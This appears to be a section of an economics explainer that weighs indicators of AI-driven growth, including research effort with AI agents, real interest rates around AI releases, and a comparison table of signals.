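Faster AI research can raise economic growth only if it leads to better products or more discoveries elsewhere. Aggregate research productivity can't show this early, because it is calculated from growth itself. Economists would have to look at individual fields, where they can measure results such as crop yields or new medicines directly. If the trend continues, most fields should need ever more research effort to maintain the same rate of progress. If research drives a break, progress should speed up in many fields without many more researchers.

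AI agents make research effort harder to count. Suppose a laboratory starts using agents for 3.1 days of work per human day, and its output of ideas doubles. Output per human researcher has doubled, but if a day of an agent's work counts as a day of research, total effort is 4.1 times what it was and research productivity has fallen by about half. Output per human researcher is the more useful figure for judging whether growth can speed up, provided that agents are cheap and companies can keep adding them.

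A large jump in research effort might also just continue the trend. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. If all American researchers used agents as heavily as OpenAI's did in August, and a day of an agent's work were worth a quarter of a human day, effective research effort would rise by 78 per cent. By their estimate, that is about 11 years' worth of the required increase.

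Carollo and colleagues write that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research in general. They cite AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure, coding tools in AI research, and the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. These examples show that AI can help with important discoveries, but not how much faster discovery has become overall. Mathematics also needs no clinical trials or factories, so it could advance much faster than medicine or manufacturing.

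Bontadini and colleagues come closer to measuring an economic effect, but their figures combine AI with all other software. Clearer evidence would be faster progress in fields such as drug development or materials, especially where researchers use AI most. That progress should also show up in what companies sell, since a laboratory can produce far more candidate drugs without more of them passing trials.

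### Real interest rates

Investors have a strong incentive to anticipate a break, and their expectations affect real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation). Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, and developed it in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and companies that expect rapid growth want to borrow more to invest, so lenders can charge a higher rate.

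In the simplest version, the real interest rate is

*r* = ρ + θ*g*.

ρ measures impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 10 per cent gives a rate of 11 per cent.

The yield on a long-term bond reflects expected growth over the bond's life. Suppose investors become certain that growth will be 2 per cent for 15 years and 10 per cent for the next 15. The average is 6 per cent, so the yield on a 30-year bond rises from 3 to 7 per cent, 15 years before growth does.

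Yields rise much less if investors are unsure that growth will accelerate. If they give this acceleration a 10 per cent chance and otherwise expect 2 per cent growth, the same formula gives a yield of 3.2 per cent. A 50 per cent chance gives 4.4 per cent, well short of halfway between the yields if investors were certain of either outcome. The bond pays the same amount in both futures, but money is worth less to people in the richer one, so that future affects the bond's price less. Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a boom, but weak evidence that they consider one impossible.

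High interest rates would be ambiguous too. Chow and his co-authors point out that fear of human extinction would also raise them, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. Government borrowing can also raise rates, and so can a rush to build data centres, even if AI then disappoints.

Nordhaus's draft instead predicts that real interest rates will fall to zero as growth accelerates. This is hard to reconcile with his own model, in which output per unit of capital keeps rising as a singularity approaches. New capital should then earn a higher return, so borrowers should be willing to pay higher real interest rates to finance it.

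In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how American bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model of bond prices, such a fall means that investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, or saw less chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or an economy of near-limitless abundance.

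The result goes against the idea that each release persuaded investors to expect a boom. But prices respond to surprises, so yields could fall after an impressive release if investors had expected something even better. Those two years also had few major releases, and other economic news affects yields over weeks. The study covers models much weaker than those of late 2026, so it can't show what investors expect now.

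### The indicators compared

The readings below cover different years, and some apply to a single company.

| Indicator | If the trend continues | If growth is about to break upwards | Latest reading | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Stays fairly stable or rises slowly | Rises quickly if machines easily replace labour | 42% of private business income in 2023 | Housing and accounting affect it, and weak links can hold it down |
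| Share paid to computers | Stays small as prices fall | Rises even as computing gets cheaper, if substitution is easy | About 2% of GDP in 2025, on the measure in Jones's talk | It can fall during rapid progress and rise in a chip shortage |
| Agents' success at AI research | Improves, but people remain the bottleneck | Improves until agents can run whole projects | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI in October 2026 | Researchers choose which tasks to delegate |
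| Pace of AI progress | Stays steady despite more help from AI | Keeps accelerating because of help from AI | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, but no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind | Results depend on the benchmarks, and companies withhold evidence |
| Discoveries outside AI | Most fields need ever more effort | Many fields speed up with few extra people | Some major successes, but little effect on total productivity so far | Famous examples don't show the overall rate |
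| Long-term real interest rates | Change little because of AI | Rise years in advance, if investors expect the break | Typically fell around AI releases in 2023 and 2024 | A small chance of a boom barely moves them, and heavy borrowing raises them |
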